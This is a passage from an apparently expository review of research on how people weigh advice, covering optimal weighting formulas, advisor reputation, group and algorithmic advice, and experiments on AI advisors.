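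Like Yaniv's students, people who saw two made-up dates seemed to know more than their first answers showed. When the far date was on the same side of their first answer as the truth and the near date was on the other side, they moved about a third of the way toward the average of the two dates. When the near date was on the truth's side instead, they did not move toward the average at all. So some of what looks like protecting one's own view is a correct suspicion that the advice is wrong.

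In *How Expert Advice Influences Decision Making*, participants estimated apartment prices and then received advice that was always the actual price. They used the advice less when it was far from their first estimate (p = 0.017), even though it could then have corrected a larger error.

A judge who can't tell whether they or their advisor is wrong could ask someone else. *Seeking advice* tests whether people consult more advisors when the advice is far from their own estimate. Another opinion can help settle the disagreement if the judge is willing to drop their own answer when it turns out to be the outlier.

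## Which features of the advisor, the judge and the situation change how much advice is taken?

Besides the distance between the two estimates, judges respond to who the advisor is, their own mood and position, and the circumstances in which they get the advice. Not all of these responses make them more accurate, because the best weight depends on how accurate the advisor is compared with the judge and how similar their errors are. An advisor's past record helps judges estimate both, but judges are also influenced by things unrelated to the advice, such as a film they watched just before the experiment.

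### The advisor's experience and record

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave judges a low, medium or high level of training on a task before showing them advice. The judges estimated how many cattle in Britain had caught a virus, using a coloured area on a map that showed how far the virus had spread and how dangerous it was. They saw the correct answers during training but only the advice during the test. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, this was the first study to report a weight of advice.

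The weights were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. All judges took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the size of the difference. This happened even when the advice was identical, so the judges must have been responding to the description of the advisor rather than to the estimates.

Even experienced judges took some advice from novices. Harvey and Fischer conclude that people are reluctant to reject help completely. The judges may also have had a good statistical reason, because a less accurate opinion can still improve a judgement if its errors are independent of the judge's. If the novice's error variance is four times the judge's and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight falls to 0. Whether taking the advice could improve accuracy therefore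 depends on how strongly the novices' errors were correlated with those of the experienced judges.

In Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, judges answered general-knowledge questions and had to work out how good their advisor was only from feedback on the correct answers. Judges randomly assigned a poor advisor came to give the advice an average weight of 0.26, while those assigned a good advisor came to give it 0.52.

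Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisors gain a reputation quickly and may lose a good one more easily than they gain it. This asymmetry can be reasonable. Suppose that good advisors make a terrible mistake on 5% of questions and poor ones on 40%, and that the judge thinks a new advisor is equally likely to be either. After one terrible mistake, the probability that the advisor is good drops from 50% to 11%. After one decent answer, it rises only to 61%, because poor advisors also give decent answers most of the time.

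The advisor's quality is the best-established influence on the weight of advice, supported by many experiments from different teams and by the pooled results of Bailey and colleagues. But judges still give good advisors too little weight. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, 96 students estimated the distances between European cities with advice from two people who had supposedly ranked 7th and 52nd out of 100. The students' own first estimates were wrong by about 48% on average, the better advisor's by 16% and the other's by 55%. If the errors were independent, the best weights would be roughly 0.90 and 0.44. The students gave 0.50 and 0.28, so they were right to give the better advisor nearly twice as much weight, but they gave both advisors too little.

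Judges can also recognise bad advice without help, though they underestimate how bad it is. In the third experiment in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze and colleagues gave 160 students advice from either the best or the worst of 76 earlier participants. Only half learned the advisor's rank. Afterwards, all 160 estimated the advisor's average error.

| Advisor | True average error | Estimate by students who knew the rank | Estimate by students who did not |
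|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 76 | 22% | 22% | 37% |
| Worst of 76 | 146% | 58% | 49% |

Even students who knew that their advisor had come last thought the advice was less than half as inaccurate as it really was.

### Advice from groups

Suppose that the advice is the average of n people's estimates. If they are all as accurate as the judge and make independent errors, averaging divides their error variance by n, and the formula for the best weight becomes:

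best weight = σ² / (σ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + 1)

The average of four people's estimates should therefore get a weight of 0.8. The judge's own estimate gets the remaining 0.2, the same as each of the four. The next table compares this benchmark with an invented judge who always gives advice a weight of 0.4, however many people it comes from.

| People behind the advice | Best weight | Judge's variance left at the best weight | Variance left at a weight of 0.4 |
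|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 44% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1% | 36% |

A weight of 0.4 is nearly ideal for advice from one advisor but much too low for the average of a large group. A judge who uses this weight keeps 60% of their own error, so the variance of their error can't fall below 0.6² = 36% of its initial value, even if the group's average is perfect.

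People seem to know that larger groups deserve more trust, but they don't act on this enough when taking advice. *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Mannes, 2009) reports four studies in which participants were asked how accurate they thought groups of different sizes were, and were also given group averages as advice. They rated larger groups as more accurate, especially when group size was obvious. They also relied more on groups than on individuals, but group size made only a modest difference, and most participants gave their own estimates too much weight.

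The benchmark is too high if group members tend to make the same mistakes as each other but not as the judge. If their errors have a correlation of ρ with each other and none with the judge's, the best weight is n / (n + 1 + (n − 1)ρ). For four people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.62 instead of 0.8. A judge who suspects that four colleagues all got their opinion from the same newspaper is right to give it less weight than four independent opinions.

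In the exchange on Cognition and Culture, however, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel describe evidence that people overestimate the value of "spurious consensus", agreement among advisors whose opinions are not independent. Estimates from similar sources lie closer together, so they look more convincing and make judges too confident. People therefore respond too little to the number of advisors, which is evidence of accuracy when their opinions are independent, and too much to agreement that comes from a shared source.

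### Advisors who agree with the judge or trust the judge

Judges who get no feedback can see which advisors agree with them but not which are accurate. *Advice-taking in the Dates task*, an appendix to Jaquiery's thesis, describes an earlier finding that people were more influenced by advisors who tended to agree with their first answers, and rated those advisors as more trustworthy. This effect was far stronger among participants who got no feedback, while those who got feedback responded more to accuracy.

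Agreement gives a judge some information about an advisor's accuracy. If a judge is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, an independent advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with the judge in 62% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree in 54%. But an advisor who makes exactly the same mistakes as the judge will agree every time and contribute nothing, so a judge who chooses advisors by how often they agree will favour advisors of this kind.

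*Trust is a two way street* argues that advisors are more persuasive when they show trust in the judge, although this trust typically has nothing to do with how accurate their advice is. Outside the laboratory, showing trust may still be some evidence of honesty, because an advisor who trusts the judge may be less likely to mislead them.

### The judge's confidence and power

Confident judges take less advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists four studies by different groups of researchers that found this, and Wang and Du's results agree. The relationship was weak in the coin-jar experiment in *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, where the correlation between confidence before the advice and the weight of advice was −0.14 and could have been due to chance.

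Confidence is useful evidence of accuracy if a judge feels surer of their more accurate answers. It is less useful for choosing between two people's answers, since one person may simply be more self-assured.

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, argue that power makes people more confident, which leads them to discount advice. In one of their four studies, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how much advice they took. The coworkers' ratings are a strength, because powerful people may think they take more advice than they do. But a survey can't rule out that people with more power also have more experience, and so need less advice.

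See and colleagues also used advice-taking tasks, which let researchers compare each final estimate with the right answer. In a summary of the work, NYU Stern reports that people with more power took less advice, were more confident in their first judgements, and made less accurate final estimates than they would have if they had taken more advice. The results were consistent across studies, and other researchers have also linked power to ignoring advice. Being in charge doesn't make someone's numerical estimates more accurate, so power is not a good reason to take less advice on tasks like these.

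### Emotion, sleep and age

Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, tested whether an emotion unrelated to the question or the advisor changes how much advice people take. In two experiments, with 109 and 107 participants, people estimated the weights of three strangers from photographs. They then watched a film clip of less than four minutes, which they believed was part of a separate study. One clip, meant to make participants angry, showed a man being treated unfairly. Another, meant to make them grateful, showed a man whose coworkers did him an unexpected favour. The neutral clip showed fish at the Great Barrier Reef. Participants wrote for a few minutes and then estimated the same weights again while seeing estimates supposedly made by another person.

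| Film clip | Weight of advice, experiment 1 | Weight of advice, experiment 2 | Trust in the advisor (1 to 7), experiment 2 | Final error, experiment 1 (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.18 | 2.4 | 19.4 |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 0.26 | 2.8 | 17.3 |
| Gratitude | 0.55 | 0.52 | 4.7 | 13.6 |

In the second experiment, participants rated their trust in the advisor before seeing any advice, by answering questions such as whether this person would repay a $40 loan. Once Gino and Schweitzer controlled for trust, the difference in the weight that the grateful and angry groups gave to advice was no longer significant. They conclude that emotions change advice taking by changing trust.

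Grateful participants were more accurate only because the advice was always within 10 pounds of the truth, while the first estimates in experiment 1 were off by about 23 pounds on average. If the advice had been poor, gratitude would have made people less accurate.

A short film clip raised the weight of advice surprisingly far, by about as much as having a good advisor instead of a poor one did in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiment. Schweitzer says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, that he never had the raw data, and that he doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results. His answers are on the *Blinded By Anger Or Feeling The Love* page of Many Co-Authors, a website where people who have published with Gino record where the data came from. This is a reason not to rely on the size of the effect, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Other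 researchers have since found that gratitude, pride, anger and shame affect advice taking, so the general claim doesn't depend on these two experiments alone. They argue that the effect depends both on whether the emotion is pleasant and on whether it concerns oneself or other people.

Tiredness may also increase advice taking. In the sleep experiment, 46 students stayed awake for 24 hours and 50 slept normally. The tired students gave advice a weight of 0.43 and the rested ones 0.34. Most of the difference came from the mediocre advisor, whose advice got a weight of 0.34 from tired students and 0.22 from rested ones. For the good advisor, the weights were 0.53 and 0.47, a difference that could be due to chance.

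The tired students may still have been able to tell good advice from bad. Their own first estimates were slightly worse, by about 6 percentage points, though this difference was not quite significant. According to the variance formula, a decline of that size would raise the best weight for the mediocre advisor from about 0.41 to 0.47, while the best weight for the good advisor would stay close to 0.9. The students also changed their weighting more for the mediocre advisor, as the formula requires.

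The result may also be partly due to the measure. Because the experimenters used absolute values, more erratic revisions by the tired students would have raised the measured weight even if the students had paid no more attention to the advice. This was the first study of sleep and advice taking, so the result needs replicating with signed weights.

The coin-jar experiment found no effect of age. It compared 156 Australian adults in three groups, with average ages of about 30, 51 and 73. Their mean weights of advice were 0.63, 0.67 and 0.62, respectively. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a fairly small effect and preregistered their hypotheses, including that older people would take more advice. Older participants rated the advice as less accurate (2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the youngest group) but gave it about the same weight.

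In the experiment on rental prices, by contrast, older adults took more advice than students. This difference may have reflected knowledge instead of age, because students and retired people may know different amounts about rents, while coins in a jar are about equally unfamiliar to both. Two studies are too few to settle the question.

All three age groups undervalued the advice, which was always within 5% of the correct number, but the weights they gave it were far above the 0.24 that Wang and Du found when students in China estimated coins in photographs. Weights can evidently differ much more between two experiments with similar questions than they did between the age groups.

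### Difficult and important questions

People take more advice on difficult questions. The main evidence comes from the experiments in Gino and Moore's *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice*. Wang and Du's finding that people also gave advice more weight when photographs were blurred provides some independent support.

The advisor usually has to answer the same question as the judge, so difficulty alone is not a reason to give advice more weight. Suppose that judge and advisor each typically miss by 10 coins when a photograph is clear and by 20 when it is blurred. The best weight is 0.5 in both cases, but moving to the midpoint helps more when the photograph is blurred, because it removes half of the error variance and that variance is four times as large. People seem to notice that they are less sure of themselves but forget that the advisor has the same problem. But difficulty is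 a good reason to take more advice if the advisor has information that the judge lacks.

The importance of a judgement had a separate effect in Harvey and Fischer's experiment. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the judgements where a mistake would be most serious. *Taking advice* interprets this as a way of sharing responsibility. Less experienced judges did not vary their use of advice with importance, perhaps because they hadn't yet learned which judgements mattered most.

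The importance of a judgement doesn't show who is more accurate either. But if people generally take too little advice, taking more when the stakes are high will usually help them, whatever the reason. The television show doesn't clearly support the idea that higher stakes make people take more advice, because how far contestants moved in the final round had no visible relation to the size of the pot.

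### Paid and requested advice

Gino (2008) found that people use paid advice more than free advice of the same quality. Gino and Schweitzer also cite Patt, Bowles and Cash (2006) as evidence that people give more weight to advice that is costly to obtain, so the evidence comes from more than one laboratory.

Money already spent can't make advice more accurate, so paying for advice of the same quality shouldn't change how much weight people give it. In ordinary life, though, people often have reason to give paid advice more weight. Good advisors can usually charge more, and people are more likely to pay when they know little about a subject. To separate these reasons from a wish not to waste money, an experimenter has to decide at random who pays and make it clear that the free advice is just as good.

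Requesting advice is also hard to study, because the people who ask for it may be the ones who need it most. Gino and Moore found the same effect of difficulty whether people received advice automatically or had to seek it. But as *Seeking advice* points out, nearly everyone who could ask for advice did, so the experiment revealed little about who asks and when.

*Seeking advice*, by Hütter and Ache, let people decide how much advice to look at. In two of its experiments, with 44 and 58 students, participants estimated the calories in 20 dishes. After each estimate they saw another person's supposed answer, and could then look at more answers for free before revising their own. They looked at about 8 answers per dish in one experiment and 10 in the other, so people are more interested in other opinions than the low weight they give advice might suggest. They looked at one or two more answers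 when the first was far from their own than when it was close.

In the first experiment (A in the table), the answers for a dish were either all close to the student's estimate or all far from it. In experiment B, only the first answer was deliberately close or far, and the rest were drawn at random based on earlier participants' estimates. The last column shows how far the students fell short of n/(n + 1).

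| Experiment and first answer | Answers seen | Weight on their average | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, close | 7.3 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| A, far | 8.8 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| B, close | 9.8 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B, far | 10.7 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

Experiment B is the better test of the benchmark because its answers resembled what a student would hear from other students. Hütter and Ache also chose dishes whose average estimate in a pretest was close to the truth, so following the average would have worked well. Yet the students gave the average of about ten answers less weight than a single equally accurate advisor deserves.

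They did give the advice more weight when they had seen more answers, but each additional answer raised the weight by only 0.015 in experiment A and 0.007 in experiment B. The shortfall from the benchmark therefore grew with the number of answers, probably mostly over the first few, since the benchmark rises from 0.50 to 0.75 between one answer and three, but only from 0.89 to 0.90 between eight and nine. Mannes found the same pattern with groups of different sizes, so two teams using different methods have found that people respond too weakly to the number of opinions.

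Hütter and Ache report higher weights in experiment A than in a similar experiment where students saw only one answer. But the students in A had also seen more advice and came from a different university, so these experiments don't show that people give advice more weight because they asked for it. A fair test would show a second group the same answers without letting them choose.

### Learning from advice over repeated questions

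These results concern how far judges revise an answer they have just given. Advice can also improve their answers to later questions. A judge whose distance estimates are nearly always longer than the advisor's may realise that they tend to overestimate, and give shorter estimates from then on.

Schultze and colleagues tested this by measuring whether judges' initial estimates became more accurate. In their first experiment, 189 students estimated 10 distances between European capitals without advice, then 20 more with or without advice. On those 20, initial estimates were off by an average of 49% for students who always had the same advisor, 46% for those who had a new one each time, and 70% for those with no advice. Before any advice, the three groups had been about equally accurate.

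The next table shows how much of the total benefit was already present in the judges' initial estimates. Judges estimated distances in the first and third experiments and the weights of household objects in the second.

| Advisor | Average error without advice | Error of later initial estimates | Error of final estimates | Share of the benefit due to learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary earlier participants (experiment 1) | 71% | 47% | 43% | 83% |
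| Best of 61 (experiment 2) | 201% | 84% | 62% | 84% |
| Middle of 61 (experiment 2) | 201% | 120% | 115% | 94% |
| Best of 76 (experiment 3) | 58% | 34% | 26% | About 75% |

Schultze and colleagues conclude that learning produced at least three-quarters of the benefit, and that moving towards the advice on each question, which most researchers study, played a minor part. The share depends on the design. On the first question, the judge has not yet learned anything, so the whole benefit comes from revising that answer. On later questions, the judge's initial estimates are closer to the advisor's, so there is less to correct. Schultze and colleagues accept that learning may matter less on tasks that judge and advisor both understand well.

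The averages also exaggerate what a typical judge learned, because a few people made enormous errors. In the first experiment, initial estimates became more accurate for 64% of students who received advice, but also for 55% of those who didn't. The difference was clearer in the third experiment, where 84% improved with the best advisor and 55% with the worst. Learning the advisor's rank didn't significantly affect these improvements.

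The weight of advice doesn't measure whether people learn from advice to make better first estimates. A judge who never changes an answer after seeing advice has a weight of 0 on every question, but may still have learned in this way. Many experiments leave no room for such learning. Yaniv's students, for example, gave all their initial estimates before they saw any advice, so those estimates couldn't improve. Experiments like that may underestimate how much people gain from having an advisor over time.

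Poor advice did not make judges' later initial estimates significantly less accurate in either experiment that tested this. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people recognise very bad advice and don't learn from it. But in the experiment on weights, students with the worst advisor had an average error of 235%, compared with 199% for those without advice. With only 33 students per group, the true effect could be anything from a small reduction in error to an increase of about 90 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out serious harm.

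## Do people weigh advice from an algorithm differently from human advice?

People often move further toward an estimate when they think it came from an algorithm than when they think it came from another person. (An algorithm here is any fixed procedure for calculating an answer, from a simple average to an AI model.) Many researchers expected the opposite, because in earlier experiments people had abandoned algorithms that were more accurate than the human alternative.

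### The early dispute

The idea that people distrust algorithms goes back at least to 1954, when experts were sceptical of the psychologist Paul Meehl's argument that statistical formulas predicted better than they did. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes how anecdotes like this became received wisdom decades before anyone tested them. The first tests gave mixed results. People who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation about an operation more often than a computer's, but people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought a computer system had produced it.

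Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) made the distrust famous in *Algorithm Aversion*. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or of a human, either themselves or someone else. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and chose it less often, even when they had just seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

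*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 paper by the same three researchers, calls this a major challenge for organisations that want accurate forecasts. It also cites experiments in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms'.

Logg and colleagues used the judge-advisor procedure instead. They gave everyone the same numerical advice and varied only its stated source.

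| Question | Participants | Weight when the label named people | Weight when it named an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the person in this photograph weigh? | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Where will these songs be in next week's chart? | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much would one stranger like another as a date? | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with a single person as the human advisor | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

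In the first three experiments, the advice was the average of many earlier participants' estimates. Because people made the estimates and a simple algorithm averaged them, the advice could truthfully be labelled as coming from either people or an algorithm. In the last experiment, participants could reasonably have expected an algorithm to be more accurate than one randomly chosen person.

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but the participants had given it less.

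These experiments compare advice from algorithms with advice from ordinary people, so they don't contradict the studies in which human experts had more influence than algorithms. A person can reasonably give more weight to an expert's advice than to an algorithm's, and more to an algorithm's than to a stranger's.

National security professionals did not show the same preference for algorithms. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the photograph question and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice however it was labelled, even on the photograph question, where their work gave them no advantage. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and about as accurate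 when it was labelled as coming from people.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to expertise, because the professionals were also older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men. With only three forecasts, the accuracy result also depends heavily on how good the advice happened to be. On one question, the advice was a 12% chance for an event that then happened.

### Why both results can hold

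Dietvorst and colleagues tested how people respond to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues tested how people respond before they know anything about its record. According to Logg and colleagues, participants in Dietvorst's 2015 experiments who had seen no past performance chose the algorithm at least as often as the human. Later authors often cited the 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, which it did not claim.

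The experiments also differed in what participants compared the algorithm with. Suppose someone gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and another person's advice a weight of 0.30. They prefer the algorithm as an advisor, but if they have to choose between its estimate and their own, they may keep their own, because they give it more weight than either advisor's. A researcher who sees only that choice could mistake ordinary egocentric discounting for a dislike of algorithms.

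Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people, using materials from one of the 2015 experiments. Participants ranked a US state by its number of departing airline passengers. Before making any estimate, they chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

The 66% is compatible with the weights below 0.5 in the other experiments because the participants here chose before they had an answer of their own to defend. They had also read that experienced analysts had built a sophisticated model.

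Seeing an algorithm make mistakes may not be enough to turn people against it. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues tried to produce this aversion in two preregistered studies (*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*). They showed participants feedback in which the algorithm was good but not perfect, then gave everyone the same advice under different labels. Participants still discounted the advice less when they thought it came from an algorithm. Describing it as a combination of human and algorithmic advice did not make participants give it further weight.

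One possible explanation is that people react less strongly to mistakes when they can compromise. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant who has lost some confidence in an algorithm can give its advice a little less weight, but participants in the 2015 experiments had to keep the algorithm or drop it. Testing this explanation would require giving two groups the same feedback and letting only one of them compromise.

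### A meta-analysis of 163 studies

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, tries to explain when people prefer AI to humans. It combines 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, and proposes that people prefer AI only when two conditions hold:

- They think that AI is more capable than humans at the task.
- They don't think that the task requires treating them as an individual.

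MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as examples of tasks where people tend to favour AI. They resist it more in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

The results fit the proposal. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). If responses follow bell curves, a randomly chosen response to the AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the human about 58% of the time in the first case and about 36% in the second.

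Individual studies vary a lot around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* estimates that when both conditions hold, 80% of new results should fall between a preference of 0.14 for humans and a preference of 0.67 for AI. By the same estimate, about one in five of these results would show a preference for humans.

The two conditions are consistent with the findings on both sides of the early dispute. People who see an algorithm make mistakes may think it less capable, and guessing a stranger's weight requires no personal treatment. The dating experiment also fits, because participants were predicting someone else's taste, not looking for a partner themselves. But the first condition explains less than it seems to, because we would expect people to prefer AI where they think it does a better job. It is harder to explain why they think so.

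The main limitation for research on advice is that many of the outcomes are attitudes. The supplement's list of articles includes studies of whether job applicants consider automated selection fair, whether readers find computer-written news credible, and how much passengers trust self-driving cars. Someone may say they trust an algorithm and then barely revise an estimate after seeing its advice. The preference for AI was stronger for attitudes than for behaviour, so the pooled figures can't be converted into a weight of advice.

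### Experiments that measure revision

Studies that do measure revision have found widely varying weights for algorithmic advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, by Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, cites a weight of 0.28 for advice from a statistical method in business forecasting and 0.25 for advice to students on drug doses for simulated patients. In another forecasting study, people gave an established algorithm almost as much weight as their own estimates.

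Pálfi and colleagues' experiment is one of the few to study experienced professionals using a real algorithm. They showed 157 British general practitioners descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients whose symptoms might indicate bowel cancer. The doctors estimated how many of 100 such patients would have the disease, then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator for general practice, and answered again. They had to retype their answer even to keep it, so sticking with it saved no effort.

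On average, the doctors' first estimates were 16.5 percentage points from the calculator's, and the doctors then moved 10.2 points toward it. The mean weight of advice was 0.54 and the median 0.60, but doctors seldom split the difference. Only 12% of the weights were between 0.4 and 0.6. Doctors ignored the calculator in 29% of cases and adopted its figure exactly in 27%.

Pálfi and colleagues note that the doctors adopted advice in full two to three times as often as judges in earlier studies of human advice. The calculator may be the reason, but the doctors were also answering different questions from the students in those studies. They had volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms, so they may have been unusually open to using one. The experiment had no group that received the same figures from a human colleague, so it can't show whether doctors treat an algorithm differently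 from a person.

Half of the doctors also read how researchers had developed the calculator from the records of 2.5 million patients and how well it separated people with cancer from those without. Reading this made no detectable difference to how much they revised their judgements. Most doctors in the study already viewed such tools positively, so the information may have done little to change their minds.

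### Why one half can be too low or too high

A mean weight of 0.54 is high for this field, but Pálfi and colleagues argue that it still shows discounting, because the best weight on the calculator's advice was probably close to 1. That is plausible for these patients, because the descriptions included only facts that the calculator uses. In a real consultation, a doctor might notice something the calculator leaves out, which could justify giving its advice less weight.

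One half is the best weight only for an advisor who is as accurate as the judge. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports a colour-judging experiment in which the best weight was sometimes far from one half. The computer's recommendations were accurate at first, then poor, then accurate again. The table compares the average weights people gave the recommendations with the best weights under the variance formula, assuming independent errors and using squared average errors in place of variances. Errors are in percentage points.

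| Recommendations | Error of first answers | Error of recommendations | Best weight (approximate) | Weight given | Error of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| Poor | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 2.75 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.79 |

While the recommendations were accurate, a constant weight of 0.5 would have cut a participant's typical error by about half, and the best weight would have cut it by about three-quarters. While they were poor, a weight of 0.5 would have left 99% of the error variance, so the participant would have gained almost nothing. The lowest weight in the table, 0.32, is the closest to the best weight for poor recommendations, 0.25. The experimenters calculated the weights in the table after truncation, so this small difference means little.

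The "simple averaging" in the title means giving a recommendation the same weight however far it is from one's own judgement, not necessarily moving to the midpoint. That weight changed with the quality of the recommendations. Only four participants consistently gave distant recommendations more weight than near ones, and none consistently gave them less.

Participants reacted strongly only after they saw the computer's mistakes. On the first trial with a poor recommendation, before they saw the correct answer, the average weight they gave the advice fell only from 0.59 to 0.50. Over the whole phase of poor recommendations, it averaged 0.32. When the recommendations became accurate again, participants did not return to their earlier weight. Their first answers were now slightly better than at the start, but their final answers were worse.

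This looks like the reaction Dietvorst and colleagues described, but people might respond the same way to a human advisor who gave bad advice for a while. The slow recovery also fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

In their last study, Logg and colleagues found that people can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still make worse use of it. They told some of the 671 participants that the advice came from one person chosen at random from a group of 314, and told others that an algorithm had produced it from the estimates of all 314.

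| Advisor | Best weight | Weight given | Shortfall | Share of the possible reduction in error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 73% |
| Algorithm using 314 people's estimates | About 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 56% |

The last column assumes that everyone's errors were independent and that participants always gave the advice exactly the average weight. On those assumptions, people with the algorithm's advice would still end up more accurate, with 44% of their initial error variance left instead of 64%. But they would miss more of the improvement that the advice could have given them.

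### When two measures rank the advisors differently

In Liu and Sinchaisri's 2026 experiment, the most influential advisor depends on how researchers calculate the weight of advice. Participants played a city manager who forecasts quantities such as applications to a grant programme. In some rounds they received advice from only one source, described as the city's own "enterprise AI", an outside "personal AI" assistant or a human expert, though the experimenters had chosen all the numbers in advance.

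| Advisor | Weight from a fitted line (95% interval) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks first by one measure and last by the other, even though both use the same answers. This can happen because the fitted weight is a regression slope, which large gaps affect most. Two invented rounds for each advisor are enough to reproduce the pattern.

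| Advisor | Weight when the gap is 10 | Weight when the gap is 100 | Average weight | Weight from a fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Human expert | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

In this example, the judge nearly ignores the enterprise AI when it almost agrees with them, but moves further toward its advice than toward the human expert's when the disagreement is large. Both numbers are correct, but the average describes a typical response, while the line mainly describes responses to large disagreements.

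Unstable ratios, which occur when the advice is close to a person's first estimate, don't explain the reversal. Liu and Sinchaisri left out cases where the two differed by less than five units when they calculated the averages in the table. The averages hardly changed when they set the limit at one or ten units, or when they stopped truncating the ratios.

Neither ranking shows that people prefer one kind of advisor. The intervals for the fitted weights overlap widely, and none of the differences between the conventional averages was statistically significant. Each source also appeared in only two rounds, with different questions and in the same order for everyone. A fair test would give identical advice under different labels, as Logg and colleagues did.

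### Advice that people don't receive

A weight measures only how much people use advice they see. In a later part of the city manager game, participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed a code before time ran out. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. Over ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never saw it, and three saw it every time. In rounds where both AIs' recommendations appeared automatically, the personal AI's recommendation had a fitted weight of 0.28. If people gave it that weight whenever they saw it, but saw it in only a quarter of rounds, its average influence across all rounds would be about 0.07.

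An AI sometimes withholds advice, for example because it is unsure. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do receive. In a preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, each with two good options and two or three poor ones. The AI advised one group on every decision, but for the other group it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random.

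The experimenters then compared how often participants in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions. In both, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice had significantly different effects on the two kinds of participant, although the small drop among everyone else could have been due to chance. People's view of their own expertise predicted how they responded when the AI gave no advice, but their actual accuracy before advice did not.

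Withholding advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. Among those whose first answer was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% when the AI always gave advice, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes gave none.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because experts have to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion. Self-rated experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But in the statistical model, reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. Participants also rated their effort at the end, so their responses to the advice may have affected the ratings.

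A higher acceptance rate isn't necessarily an improvement here either, because a participant who switched from one good option to the other gained nothing. In an exploratory analysis, withholding advice did improve the final accuracy of self-rated experts relative to other participants. But the AI never gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether experts who stay receptive would also accept more of its mistakes. The experiment also had no human advisor, and experts might respond the same way to a colleague who gives advice less often.
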